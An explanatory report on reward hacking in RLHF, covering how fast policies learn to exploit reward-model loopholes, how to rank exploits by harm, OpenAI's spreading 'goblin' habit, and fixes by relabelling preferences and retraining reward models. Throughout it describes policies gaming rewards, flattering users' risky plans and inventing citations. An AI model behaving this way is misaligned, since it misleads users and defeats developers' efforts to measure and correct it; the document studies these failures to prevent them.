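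The formula omits the order of the prompts and the number of answers per prompt, though both affect how fast an exploit spreads. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models in 325 runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded the step at which half the answers exploited the loophole. A policy that exploited it more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. Drawing more answers per prompt and ordering the tasks from easy to hard both made the models reach it sooner.

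They then fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the timing for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new recipes. Its median prediction was off by 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate based on five real runs of each recipe. However, programs scored these answers, not a reward model. The simulator also needs a detector for the exploit, so the developer must already know about it. An overoptimized policy's catalogue lists exploits to detect, so a developer with logs from a few small runs could try the same method.

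### Planted biases and spreading habits

The best evidence on which exploits a real training run would reach comes from an experiment with known exploits. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in a model judge, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on a rubric score between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected one chosen feature. They tested four features on two kinds of task. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus was inflating the reward and the feature was spreading among high-scoring answers.

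| Planted feature | Instruction-following tasks | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Kind or reassuring closing | Never | Step 68 |
| Praise for the answer itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Fixed three-part structure | Step 301 | Never |

The bonus was the same in all eight settings, so something else must explain why some features spread within 100 steps and others never did. For the first 60 steps, Wang and colleagues divided the odds of finding each feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. The three features that the policy exploited first had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, the three-part structure had 0.86, and self-praise had 0.53 and 0.57. Training on successful answers also reinforces the features that tend to appear in them. In the formula, answers with the feature and answers without it also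 differ in quality, and that difference adds to the feature's bonus or subtracts from it.

Six starting dates is a small sample, and the features may have differed in their base rates. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features that never spread were too rare, since few answers to an instruction-following task end with a blessing and few medical answers have a rigid three-part form. That explanation fits the sampling calculation, but they did not train for longer to see whether these features would eventually spread.

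Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 moved the start of exploitation of the favoured phrases in medical answers from step 133 to step 70, but moved that of the three-part structure only from step 316 to step 262. Once the structure had caught on, its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. The structure was difficult for the policy to write. When Wang and colleagues asked for it directly, the policy produced it in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A stronger policy may therefore learn a difficult exploit faster than a weak one does.

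In Baldo and colleagues' runs, features that nobody had planted spread widely. Over 200 steps, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the writing experiment, almost all stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Both measurements used prompts from outside the training data. The habits also spread to the writing policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of that reasoning that named the forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

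### How much harm does an exploit do?

An exploit that a run reaches early can do less damage than one it reaches late. In the medical runs of Wang and colleagues, a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4 on a health benchmark. The policy that learned reassuring closings by step 68 scored 43.2, while the one that discovered self-praise only at step 460 scored 36.1. Severity should therefore be estimated separately from how early a run reaches the exploit, and four questions help with that estimate.

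The most basic criterion for ranking exploits is how much one occurrence harms the person who receives the answer. A needless apology wastes a second of reading, while a made-up drug interaction could change which medications someone takes.

The harm may also be to someone other than the user. If a policy endorses a user's bad treatment of a friend, the user may rate the answer highly even though it harms the friend. User ratings don't measure this harm, so the developer has to look for people outside the conversation whom the answer could affect.

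How much an exploit matters also depends on whether users would notice it. Readers can skip padding they recognize, and they may complain about it, which alerts the developer. A convincing error does damage because users don't notice it, so they don't report it either. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an exploit is harmless.

Finally, harm can add up across answers. Baldo and colleagues observe that starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies start that way. On their counselling benchmark, the score for natural, unformulaic communication, which repetition damages, fell by 0.77 points between the policy's best checkpoint and the end of training, while the other four scores fell by 0.12 to 0.25.

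Comparisons between two single answers can't detect this. A reader given one story about a galactic empire may enjoy it, and tests with counterfactual pairs would reveal no fault in either the reward model or the raters. To measure harm that accumulates, a developer can show judges ten answers from the trained policy together, with ten from the reference policy for comparison. Letting the reward model see the policy's earlier replies isn't enough to fix the problem. When Baldo and colleagues did this in training on multi-turn conversations, the reward still rose while the benchmark score fell.

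Ranking the exploits requires turning the answers to these questions into numbers. The scale below is invented. Its steps are multiples of ten because exploits differ far more in harm than a scale from 1 to 5 can express.

| Harm per occurrence | Typical consequence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The reader barely registers it |
| 1 | Brief irritation or slower reading |
| 10 | The reader has to ask again or redo a small task |
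| 100 | The reader believes something false and acts on it, at some cost |
| 1,000 | Serious loss of money, health or safety |

Such a scale makes a thousand irritations equal to one serious loss, and not everyone would accept that. A developer who rejects it can rank the most serious exploits separately and use the scale only for the rest.

### The goblins

A low severity score can be right for a single answer and still lead to a poor decision. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how a trivial verbal habit persisted across several generations of the company's models.

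After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit did not seem especially alarming at the time, and a little goblin in a metaphor could even be charming.

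With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase in mentions of goblins. A second investigation found that most came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the two words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. A catalogue of exploits would list this as an unintended reward bonus for the two words that applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present.

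The habit did not stay there. As mentions increased in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, and also describes a loop that could have reinforced it. The policy wrote answers with goblins in them, some of those answers became examples for supervised training, and the model grew more comfortable with goblins. A search of the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

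OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of creatures.

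The early assessment judged severity reasonably, but it treated prevalence at one moment as if it were stable. A 175% rise means that mentions had multiplied by 2.75. If a habit started in 0.1% of answers and grew by that factor four times, it would reach nearly 6%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual share of answers. A catalogue should record each exploit's prevalence, its growth between versions, and whether the policy's answers will become training data for the next model. Finding the cause of a growing exploit early may be worthwhile even if nobody yet minds the symptom.

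### Combining the factors

The most direct way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them. For each exploit, the developer estimates the share of prompts on which it can appear, how much training will raise its prevalence on those prompts, and the average harm per occurrence. The product of these three estimates is the expected harm that training adds. It matters to use the rise in prevalence instead of total prevalence for features such as lists, which the reference policy already uses often.

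Engineers commonly use a different method, failure mode and effects analysis. They score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect before it reaches a customer, and then multiply the three scores. Including detection is useful for exploits, since convincing errors can pass every check that a developer normally runs. Multiplying the scores is harder to justify, because they are only ranks. Raising the occurrence score from 2 to 4 doubles the product, although the real frequency may have risen a hundredfold. A dangerous exploit that scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection gets the same product, 60, as a cosmetic one that scores 2, 10 and 3.

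A risk matrix is simpler still. It sorts frequency and severity into a few bands each and assigns a priority to each combination. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such grids can give very different risks the same rating and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a grid has a boundary at 30% prevalence and puts harms from 10 to 100 in one band. An exploit with a prevalence of 31% and a harm of 11 gets a higher rating than one with a prevalence of 29% and a harm of 90, although the second does nearly eight times as much harm averaged over all answers.

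Cox found that matrices perform worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, and can then do worse than choosing at random. Exploit catalogues probably have that pattern, because a developer soon notices an exploit that is both common and severe. A developer can still use a matrix to separate entries that obviously need attention from those that obviously don't. Rough numbers are better than bands for ranking the entries in between, as long as the developer checks whether the ranking holds when the guesses change.

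### Ranking five exploits

The following catalogue is invented. In the overoptimized policy, all five exploits appear in more than 95% of the answers where they could appear, so prevalence there doesn't help rank them. The developer plans an ordinary run of 200 steps, with 512 answers per step and β set to 0.1. The base rate and predicted prevalence cover only prompts where the exploit can appear.

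| Exploit | Prompts where it can appear | Base rate | Reward bonus | Predicted prevalence | Harm per occurrence | Added harm per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery of risky plans | 1% | 5% | 0.3 | 51% | 200 | 930 |
| Invented citations | 10% | 1% | 0.3 | 17% | 50 | 790 |
| Lists where prose would be clearer | 50% | 20% | 0.2 | 65% | 1 | 220 |
| Stock opening | 100% | 2% | 0.4 | 53% | 0.1 | 51 |
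| Redundant spacing | 100% | One in a million | 1.0 | 2% at the optimum, probably never in practice | 0.1 | 2.2 at the optimum, probably none in practice |

The harm figures are averages that include people who aren't taken in. Flattery of a risky plan gets 200, assuming one user in five acts on the plan and suffers a loss of 1,000. Invented citations get 50, assuming half the readers believe them and suffer a loss of 100 each.

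Redundant spacing ranks last even though it has by far the largest bonus. The formula gives it a prevalence of 2%, but it has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all during the run. The overoptimized policy found it because the developer trained that policy for many times as many steps. Flattery of risky plans ranks first, although it affects fewer than six in every thousand answers. A developer reading a random sample of a hundred answers would probably see dozens of stock openings and no flattery of this kind.

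Invented citations could overtake flattery at the top of the ranking. This would happen if 60% of readers believed the citations instead of 50%, or if the developer trained harder. With β at 0.05, flattery adds about 1,800 units of harm and invented citations about 4,000, because flattery is already close to its ceiling while citations still have room to spread. The developer therefore has to recalculate the ranking when the training recipe changes. Scores for severity, occurrence and detection might also favour citations, at 7 × 4 × 9 = 252 against 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 for flattery, because a reviewer can recognize a risky plan in the prompt but has to look up each reference. None of these changes brings lists or stock openings near the top.

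Lower in the ranking, the order depends on how much the stock opening annoys people who see it in every second answer. If repetition raises its harm from 0.1 to 0.5, its total rises to about 250 and it overtakes lists. Its rank also assumes a single training run. If the developer trains the next reference policy on this policy's answers, the stock opening could start the next run at a base rate of 53%, and the same bonus and β would then raise it to 98%.

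## When does relabelling the preference data help?

Relabelling means changing the recorded choices that a reward model is trained on. It is the direct remedy for a rater flaw, because a reward model that accurately reflects its raters' choices will still have the flaw after retraining on the same labels. If 88% of hurried raters choose answers with invented statistics, a reward model retrained on their labels will again add about 2 points for such statistics.

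In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge that writes out its reasons along with its verdict. In a synthetic experiment, the judge picked up fewer of the biases in its training data than a model that outputs only a score. They attribute this partly to the judge's knowledge from before its training on preference data. That knowledge can help only with flaws that the base model doesn't share.

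### Ways of changing the labels

The strongest change is to reverse a label, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one. Dropping the pair is milder because it removes the bad evidence without replacing it, so the reward model relies on its other pairs and its base model's tendencies. Reweighting keeps every label but makes some slices of the data count for less. A developer worried about flattery could give less weight to Chatbot Arena, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validation than in Community Alignment. But each slice contains many preferences, and reducing its weight weakens the good ones too.

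The slowest option is to collect new labels under better conditions, and the right conditions depend on the flaw. Raters who reward padding may need different instructions, while those who accept convincing errors may need more time, relevant expertise or help checking facts.

Some evidence suggests that the labeller's instructions affect how strongly the labels favour longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) compared two datasets in which GPT-4 chose the better answer. In one, GPT-4 gave a general preference, and the preferred answers were on average 36% longer than the rejected ones. In the other, it first scored each answer on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the preferred answers were 13% longer. The two datasets' answers also came from different models, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference.

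*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking assistant that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, selects quotations and explains its verdict. Such help can mislead a whole group of raters in the same direction. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a question that three unassisted raters all answered correctly. Three others, who saw two candidate answers with a short reason for each, all chose the wrong one. This is one of two cases chosen as illustrations, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, showing raters the quotations without the assistant's verdict is safer.

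### Finding the pairs and judging them again

Relabelling starts with finding pairs in which only one answer has the feature, or one has much more of it. A language model can do this from the description in the catalogue entry. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no description in advance. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses the difference in terms of 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, and another model tests the description on 300 more pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length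 held equal.

Across seven datasets, these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did, so the list misses part of what a reward model learns. The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding convincing errors.

The developer next draws a sample of the pairs for a second judgement. The sample should include both pairs the feature won and pairs it lost, and the new judges shouldn't see the original choice. Reviewing only the wins biases the result against the feature. Suppose a feature won 60 of 100 pairs for good reasons, and careful judges disagree with any given label 20% of the time by chance. If they review only the wins, they reverse 12 of them, and the feature now loses by 48 to 52. If they review all the pairs,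 they also reverse 8 losses, and the feature still wins by 56 to 44.

The judges then work under the conditions chosen to correct the flaw, and the developer changes a label only if the first choice depended on the feature. To test this, the developer can edit the feature out of the winning answer and show the pair to new raters under the original conditions. If the answer now loses, the feature probably decided the first choice. Asking raters for their reasons is cheaper but less reliable. In Community Alignment, 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% when the features were drawn at random from the inactive ones.

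This last check guards against confounded data. Movva and colleagues found that mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning in Community Alignment by 34 percentage points. After reading the examples, they concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. Hostility to the environment seemed an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Reversing the labels would have taught a reward model to favour irrelevant remarks.

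### How many labels have to change?

In a hypothetical dataset of health questions, 1,000 pairs contain one answer with a made-up percentage and one without. Raters chose the answer with the made-up percentage in 600 of those pairs. If the answers are otherwise equally good on average, those choices support a bonus of 0.41 points for including the percentage.

| Change to the labels | Made-up percentage wins | It loses | Bonus the labels support |
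|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 0.41 |
| Reverse 50 wins | 550 | 450 | 0.20 |
| Reverse 100 wins | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Drop 200 wins | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Count each win as two thirds of a label | 400 | 400 | 0 |

If answers with the feature win a share p of n pairs, balancing the preferences takes n(p − ½) reversed labels or twice as many deleted pairs. A partial correction can still greatly reduce the feature's prevalence. With β at 0.05, a 60% preference would raise a feature from 0.1% of answers to 77%, but after 50 reversals the predicted prevalence is only 5%.

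Finding the labels to reverse takes a lot of work. If three judges each spend ten minutes on every pair, reviewing all 1,000 pairs takes 500 hours. A sample of 200 would show roughly what share of the labels is wrong, but correcting just the 20 bad labels found there would only move the split to 580 against 420. The developer also has to review the other 800 pairs, or train a model on the sample to sort them.

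An even split is not always the right target. If the judges choose the made-up percentage in only 45% of pairs, the developer should reverse 150 labels. But if answers with percentages are usually better researched in other ways, they should win more than half the time, and forcing an even split would teach the reward model to penalize percentages themselves. The developer should therefore let the judges' decisions determine how many labels to reverse, then retrain the reward model and measure the bonus again on counterfactual pairs.

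### What happened when researchers changed labels

Movva and colleagues tested reversal on Chatbot Arena, where refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer typically declined a toxic request and the other complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the second.

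A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original votes answered 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard test correctly, where guessing would score 25%. After the team reversed the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest, a new reward model trained on the data scored 46.2%. Changes in accuracy in other areas, such as mathematics and instruction following, were within the margin of error. The reversed pairs were a small part of the data, which came from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons.

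The experiment is good evidence that reversing labels can change what a reward model learns about one feature without damaging the rest. The team did not train a policy against the corrected model, so the experiment doesn't show how much safer the policy would have become. They chose which labels to reverse by the strength of the feature, without judging each of the 1,000 pairs again. This method works only if nearly all the strongest examples have the same fault.

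Reversal does much worse when it is unclear what is wrong with a label. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. The most consistent was a vote among six public reward models, which flagged a pair when most of them preferred the rejected answer. They then either dropped or reversed the flagged pairs and trained a policy directly on the resulting data. The table gives the average score that a seventh reward model assigned to each policy's answers.

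| Dataset | Original labels | Flagged pairs dropped | Flagged pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.3 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Of 50 flagged pairs read from HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that supplied no product data. In those pairs, neither answer was much good, so reversing the label could not help. Some of the flagged labels were already correct. A developer should therefore reverse a label only after establishing what was wrong with the original choice, and drop pairs that are only suspect.

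Using reward models to find rater flaws is also risky. If all six voting models have learned to reward confident errors, they will flag the pairs in which a careful rater rejected one, and the seventh may score the result highly.

When the feature is common, dropping the pairs that contain it removes much of the data and can make the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which an answer used bold text or lists, which removed 57% of the data. The share of counterfactual pairs in which the reward model ranked the bold version of an answer above the plain one fell from 89% to 49%. For lists, it fell from 92.5% to 52.5%. But accuracy on the four parts of a standard test also fell, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

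### How little biased data it takes

Raters do have some preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks and a more affirmative tone. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also tended to choose answers with emojis and links, which people did not. The study compared chosen answers with rejected ones, so better content may explain part of the pattern. As with length, having a model relabel the data could make the bias worse.

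The team then measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour formatted responses. They removed the formatted pairs from a dataset, then added counterfactual pairs in which the formatted version was always labelled as better.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version ranked higher | List version ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
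| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These rankings don't measure the size of the bonus, and the added pairs were unusually effective training data because they differed only in format and no other pair contradicted them. Ordinary flawed labels are noisier. Even so, a review that misses a few hundred consistent pairs could leave much of the exploit in place, especially if the developer has removed the pairs that favored the opposite.

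### A shift that raters share

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains why more labels of the same kind don't average out a possible bias caused by raters' state while they work. If the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer changes by δ when raters are under strain, and they produce a share f of the labels in that condition, the average preference moves from p to p + fδ.

Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters worn down by distressing material, and that this makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. An answer that would have been chosen 50% of the time is then chosen 53% of the time, which adds 0.12 to its reward. With β at 0.05, that multiplies the odds of a comforting answer by 11. The random error in the measured share is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent labels and about 0.16 with 100,000. The three-point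 shift stays the same size, so the extra labels only make the reward model fit it more precisely.

The shift remains even if each rater is affected independently. Shared conditions add a different problem, because raters who resemble one another provide less independent information. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. High agreement among them would be poor evidence that they are right.

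The paper presents an argument and an audit design, but no experiment. Its numbers are illustrative, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare answers. After accounting for differences in topic, the audit would look for preferences that drift during a working session or change abruptly after a new policy. A developer who finds such drift should send the affected pairs to rested raters on a different schedule, because relabelling under the old conditions could reproduce it.

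### Whose judgement replaces the raters'?

Relabelling can amount to developers replacing other people's preferences with their own, as in the Chatbot Arena experiment. Visitors who voted for the answer that complied with a toxic request might have voted the same way with more time or information. The harm to others may well justify reversing their votes, but doing so enforces a safety policy rather than correcting a mistake.

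In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' judgement to more cases than the developers have time for, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that developers may freely overrule raters only when raters have the first role, and that the right role depends on the question.

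Raters provide evidence about whether a medication dose is correct, but people with relevant knowledge provide better evidence. Replacing hurried raters' labels with a pharmacist's is therefore no more paternalistic than looking up the dose. Labels on whether a phrase is offensive are evidence of what a community thinks, so the developer needs a representative group of raters and should preserve their disagreements. Coyne thinks developers may largely choose the tone they prefer. He favours giving a representative group the authority to decide on political controversies, and a developer who then reversed the group's labels would defeat the purpose of giving it that authority.

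This answers the objection for made-up statistics and broken programs, where the raters were trying to find the truth and would accept the correction. It is a weaker answer for flattery, which mixes facts with people's wishes about how a model should speak to them. A developer can correct labels that endorsed a false claim and keep the preference for a warm tone. Coyne also warns against presenting data as the public's judgement when developers have kept control of it. A log of every changed label, with the reason and the person responsible, would let outsiders check the changes.

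### When the experts disagree

Better-qualified judges don't always produce better labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model answers about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0.40 is usually the lowest acceptable value. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

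The disagreement was systematic. The psychiatrists' average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and interviews suggested that one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their ratings would produce a compromise that none of them holds. Three experts are too few to show how common such splits are, but the study does show that shared training and instructions may not prevent them.

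Annotators can resolve some disagreements through discussion. When three annotators with doctorates ranked research reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed their differences, and the team discarded the cases that remained unresolved. But annotators can also come to agree because one of them argues well, so the developer should keep their initial, independent verdicts.

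Experts doing triage also have a narrower question to answer: whether a particular feature improves a reply, rather than which reply is best. Psychiatrists who differ over how directive a reply should be may still agree that an invented statistic doesn't improve it. If they disagree about the feature itself, the developer has to choose a standard openly or leave those pairs out. Forcing the experts to decide anyway can create a new exploit. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposing preferences tended to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format.

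### When the old pairs don't contain the exploit

A preference label gives information about a feature only if the two answers differ in it. Movva and colleagues found that how a dataset's answers are produced largely determines which features vary. The answers in the PRISM dataset came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in what they recommended. An overoptimized policy may write things that appear in neither dataset, and relabelling can't correct those because there are no labels for them to change.

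If raters never compared responses on a feature, a bonus for it probably comes from the reward model rather than from their labels, unless the feature resembles something they did reward. For example, raters who liked precise figures in ordinary answers may have taught the reward model to value the invented quotations that a later policy produces.

In that case, the developer can correct the labels on the related pairs and collect judgements of the trained policy's answers, mixed with answers from the reference policy. The raters need the better conditions from the start, because hurried raters would probably approve of the new quotations too, and training on their labels would then directly reinforce the exploit.

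## When does retraining the reward model remove an exploit?

If raters reject an exploit when they see it, their labels don't need correcting. The reward model hasn't been trained on enough examples to learn that they reject it, and a developer can add those examples and retrain it. Retraining is therefore the natural remedy for reward model error, including error from confounded data, but it doesn't help with a rater flaw.

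### The recipe

The developer collects answers from the overoptimized policy that show the exploit and pairs each with a sound answer to the same prompt, such as one from the reference policy. The developer labels the sound answer as preferred, adds the new pairs to the original preference data, and trains the reward model on both. The original pairs keep the reward model from forgetting raters' other preferences. Training can start again from the base model or, with less compute, continue from the existing reward model.

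The number of new pairs matters as much as their labels. In the earlier example of confounded data, the more accurate answer always won and had bullet points in 90% of pairs, so the reward model learned to add a 2.2-point bonus for bullet points. Suppose the developer has 1,000 such pairs and adds new ones in which the less accurate answer has the bullet points and loses. If the reward model can judge accuracy as well in the new pairs as in the old ones, the bonus changes as follows.

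| New pairs added | Bullet points win | They lose | Bonus the labels support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 900 | 500 | 0.6 |
| 800 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 2,600 | 900 | 2,700 | −1.1 |

Every label in the last row is correct, but the retrained reward model penalizes bullet points. A developer can avoid this by also including pairs in which a good answer has the feature and wins, and by measuring the reward bonus for the feature on counterfactual pairs after retraining.

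Pairs that differ only in the exploit need even more careful labelling. If 40% of raters prefer the version with the exploit, labelling it as worse every time teaches the reward model a much stronger dislike than raters have. About 40% of the labels for those pairs should favour the version with the exploit.

### Retraining against five features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* wrote the exploits into existing answers instead of collecting them from a policy. It took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer had the exploited feature, and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the answer that raters had rejected. The raters' choice should still hold as long as the rewrite doesn't improve the answer. The paper used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, it also mixed in 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. It then continued training the same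 four reward models it had tested.

On average, the models conflicted with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The table shows the change for each feature, in percentage points.

| Feature | Model ranks the version with the feature first | Model conflicts with the human majority | 95% interval for the change in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
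| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Retraining worked best on vagueness and jargon, which the reward models had clearly favoured more than people did. After retraining, the models ranked the version with jargon first in about 22% of pairs, close to people's 21%. For length, the gap between the models' overall rate and people's shrank by more than half, but the models' rankings conflicted with people's on almost as many individual pairs as before, perhaps because the raters agreed so little about length.

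After retraining, conflicts over structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and conflicts over flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before retraining, the models had ranked structured answers first about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often. As far as rankings can show, they had no excess preference for the new pairs to remove. The team attributes the rises to overcorrection.

Both rises are small enough to be chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence of harm, but the bullet-point arithmetic does predict a rise. A developer who treated people's real liking for lists as a reward model error would pay for hundreds of new pairs and get a reward model that matched its raters less well. It is therefore worth asking raters directly before retraining, to confirm that they favour the feature less than the reward model does.

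A catalogue usually has many entries, so retraining separately for each would be slow. The team also retrained once on a pool of 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. This achieved most of the correction that separate retraining did, but lowered the score on a standard test of reward models by about 0.9%. They didn't train a policy against any of the retrained models, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these features a policy would still exploit.

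### A retrained model that a policy exploited again

Baldo and colleagues did train a policy after retraining their counselling reward model, and the policy exploited the new model too.

During an earlier run, a language model had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking the client several questions at once. For each new pair, the team chose a preferred reply that showed none of these habits and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model, and matched it with a reply to the same prompt that showed at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to roughly 30,000 original samples.

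The reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after. The extra data did no visible damage, but accuracy on a fixed test set can't show that retraining has worked. When the team trained a policy against the new model, the reward kept rising while the score on the counselling benchmark rose and then fell, as before.

The team lists 15 habits that emerged with the new reward model and says they mostly differ from the original ones. The clearest new habit is extreme brevity, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." Many of the original habits made replies longer, so the rejected replies in the new pairs were probably wordy. The reward model may have learned from them to score shorter replies higher, which would be another case of overcorrection.

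However, about six of the 15 closely resemble habits on the old list. Both lists include "Stacked multi-part questions" under that name, and both describe, in slightly different words, the habit of repeating what the client has said before asking a question. Retraining may therefore have failed to remove some of the original errors. Baldo and colleagues didn't report the reward bonus for each old habit before and after retraining, which would have distinguished errors that survived from new ones that replaced them.

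Removing one exploit can make another more common when the two compete for the same place in an answer. Suppose two stock openings each have a base rate of 2%, and the reward model gives one a bonus of 0.6 points and the other 0.5. With β at 0.1, the best possible policy uses them in 67% and 25% of answers. If retraining removes the larger bonus completely, the other opening rises from 25% to 75%, which a developer who checked only the first opening would miss.

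The team used the old reward model's scores to choose the preferred replies, which may also have preserved errors that nobody had listed. Those scores reflect both quality and whatever the old model wrongly rewards. Suppose an unlisted habit appears in half of the preferred replies but only a quarter of the rejected ones. If it occurs independently in the two replies, then among pairs where only one reply has the habit, that reply is preferred three times as often as it is rejected, and the new pairs support a bonus of 1.1 points for the habit. Asking psychologists to choose between the replies without using the old scores would avoid this.

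The experiment shows that thousands of examples of known exploits aren't necessarily enough to protect a reward model from further training. It covers one task, one reward model and one round of retraining, so it can't show that retraining always fails.

### Attacking the reward model between rounds

Bukharin and colleagues report better results from a more aggressive search for errors. They train an adversarial policy to write answers that score high on the target reward model and low on a second one. They keep an answer only if the target scores it above the reference policy's average for that prompt and the two models disagree about it unusually strongly. Each kept answer becomes the rejected answer in a new preference pair, and the preferred answer is one from the reference policy that scored above average.

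They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that one in turn. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models without showing reward hacking. They tested this with both a gold reward model and real preference data. This is stronger evidence for retraining than an improved test score, because it includes the effect on policy training.

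Nobody has to label the new pairs, which saves money, but the method depends on disagreement being a reliable sign of a bad answer. In a synthetic test, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 among the adversarial answers and only −0.05 among ordinary ones. Disagreement therefore identifies bad answers when it is extreme, but it is almost no help in judging the answers a policy normally writes.

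The search can also miss faults that the two reward models share. In the synthetic tests, both models were trained on the same preference data and differed only in the random seed that set its order. Confounded pairs or a flaw in the raters' judgment would push both models towards the same preference, leaving the adversarial policy no disagreement to exploit. The method is therefore well suited to finding gibberish or missing punctuation that only one model overrates, but less likely to find an undeserved bonus for bullet points that both models learned.

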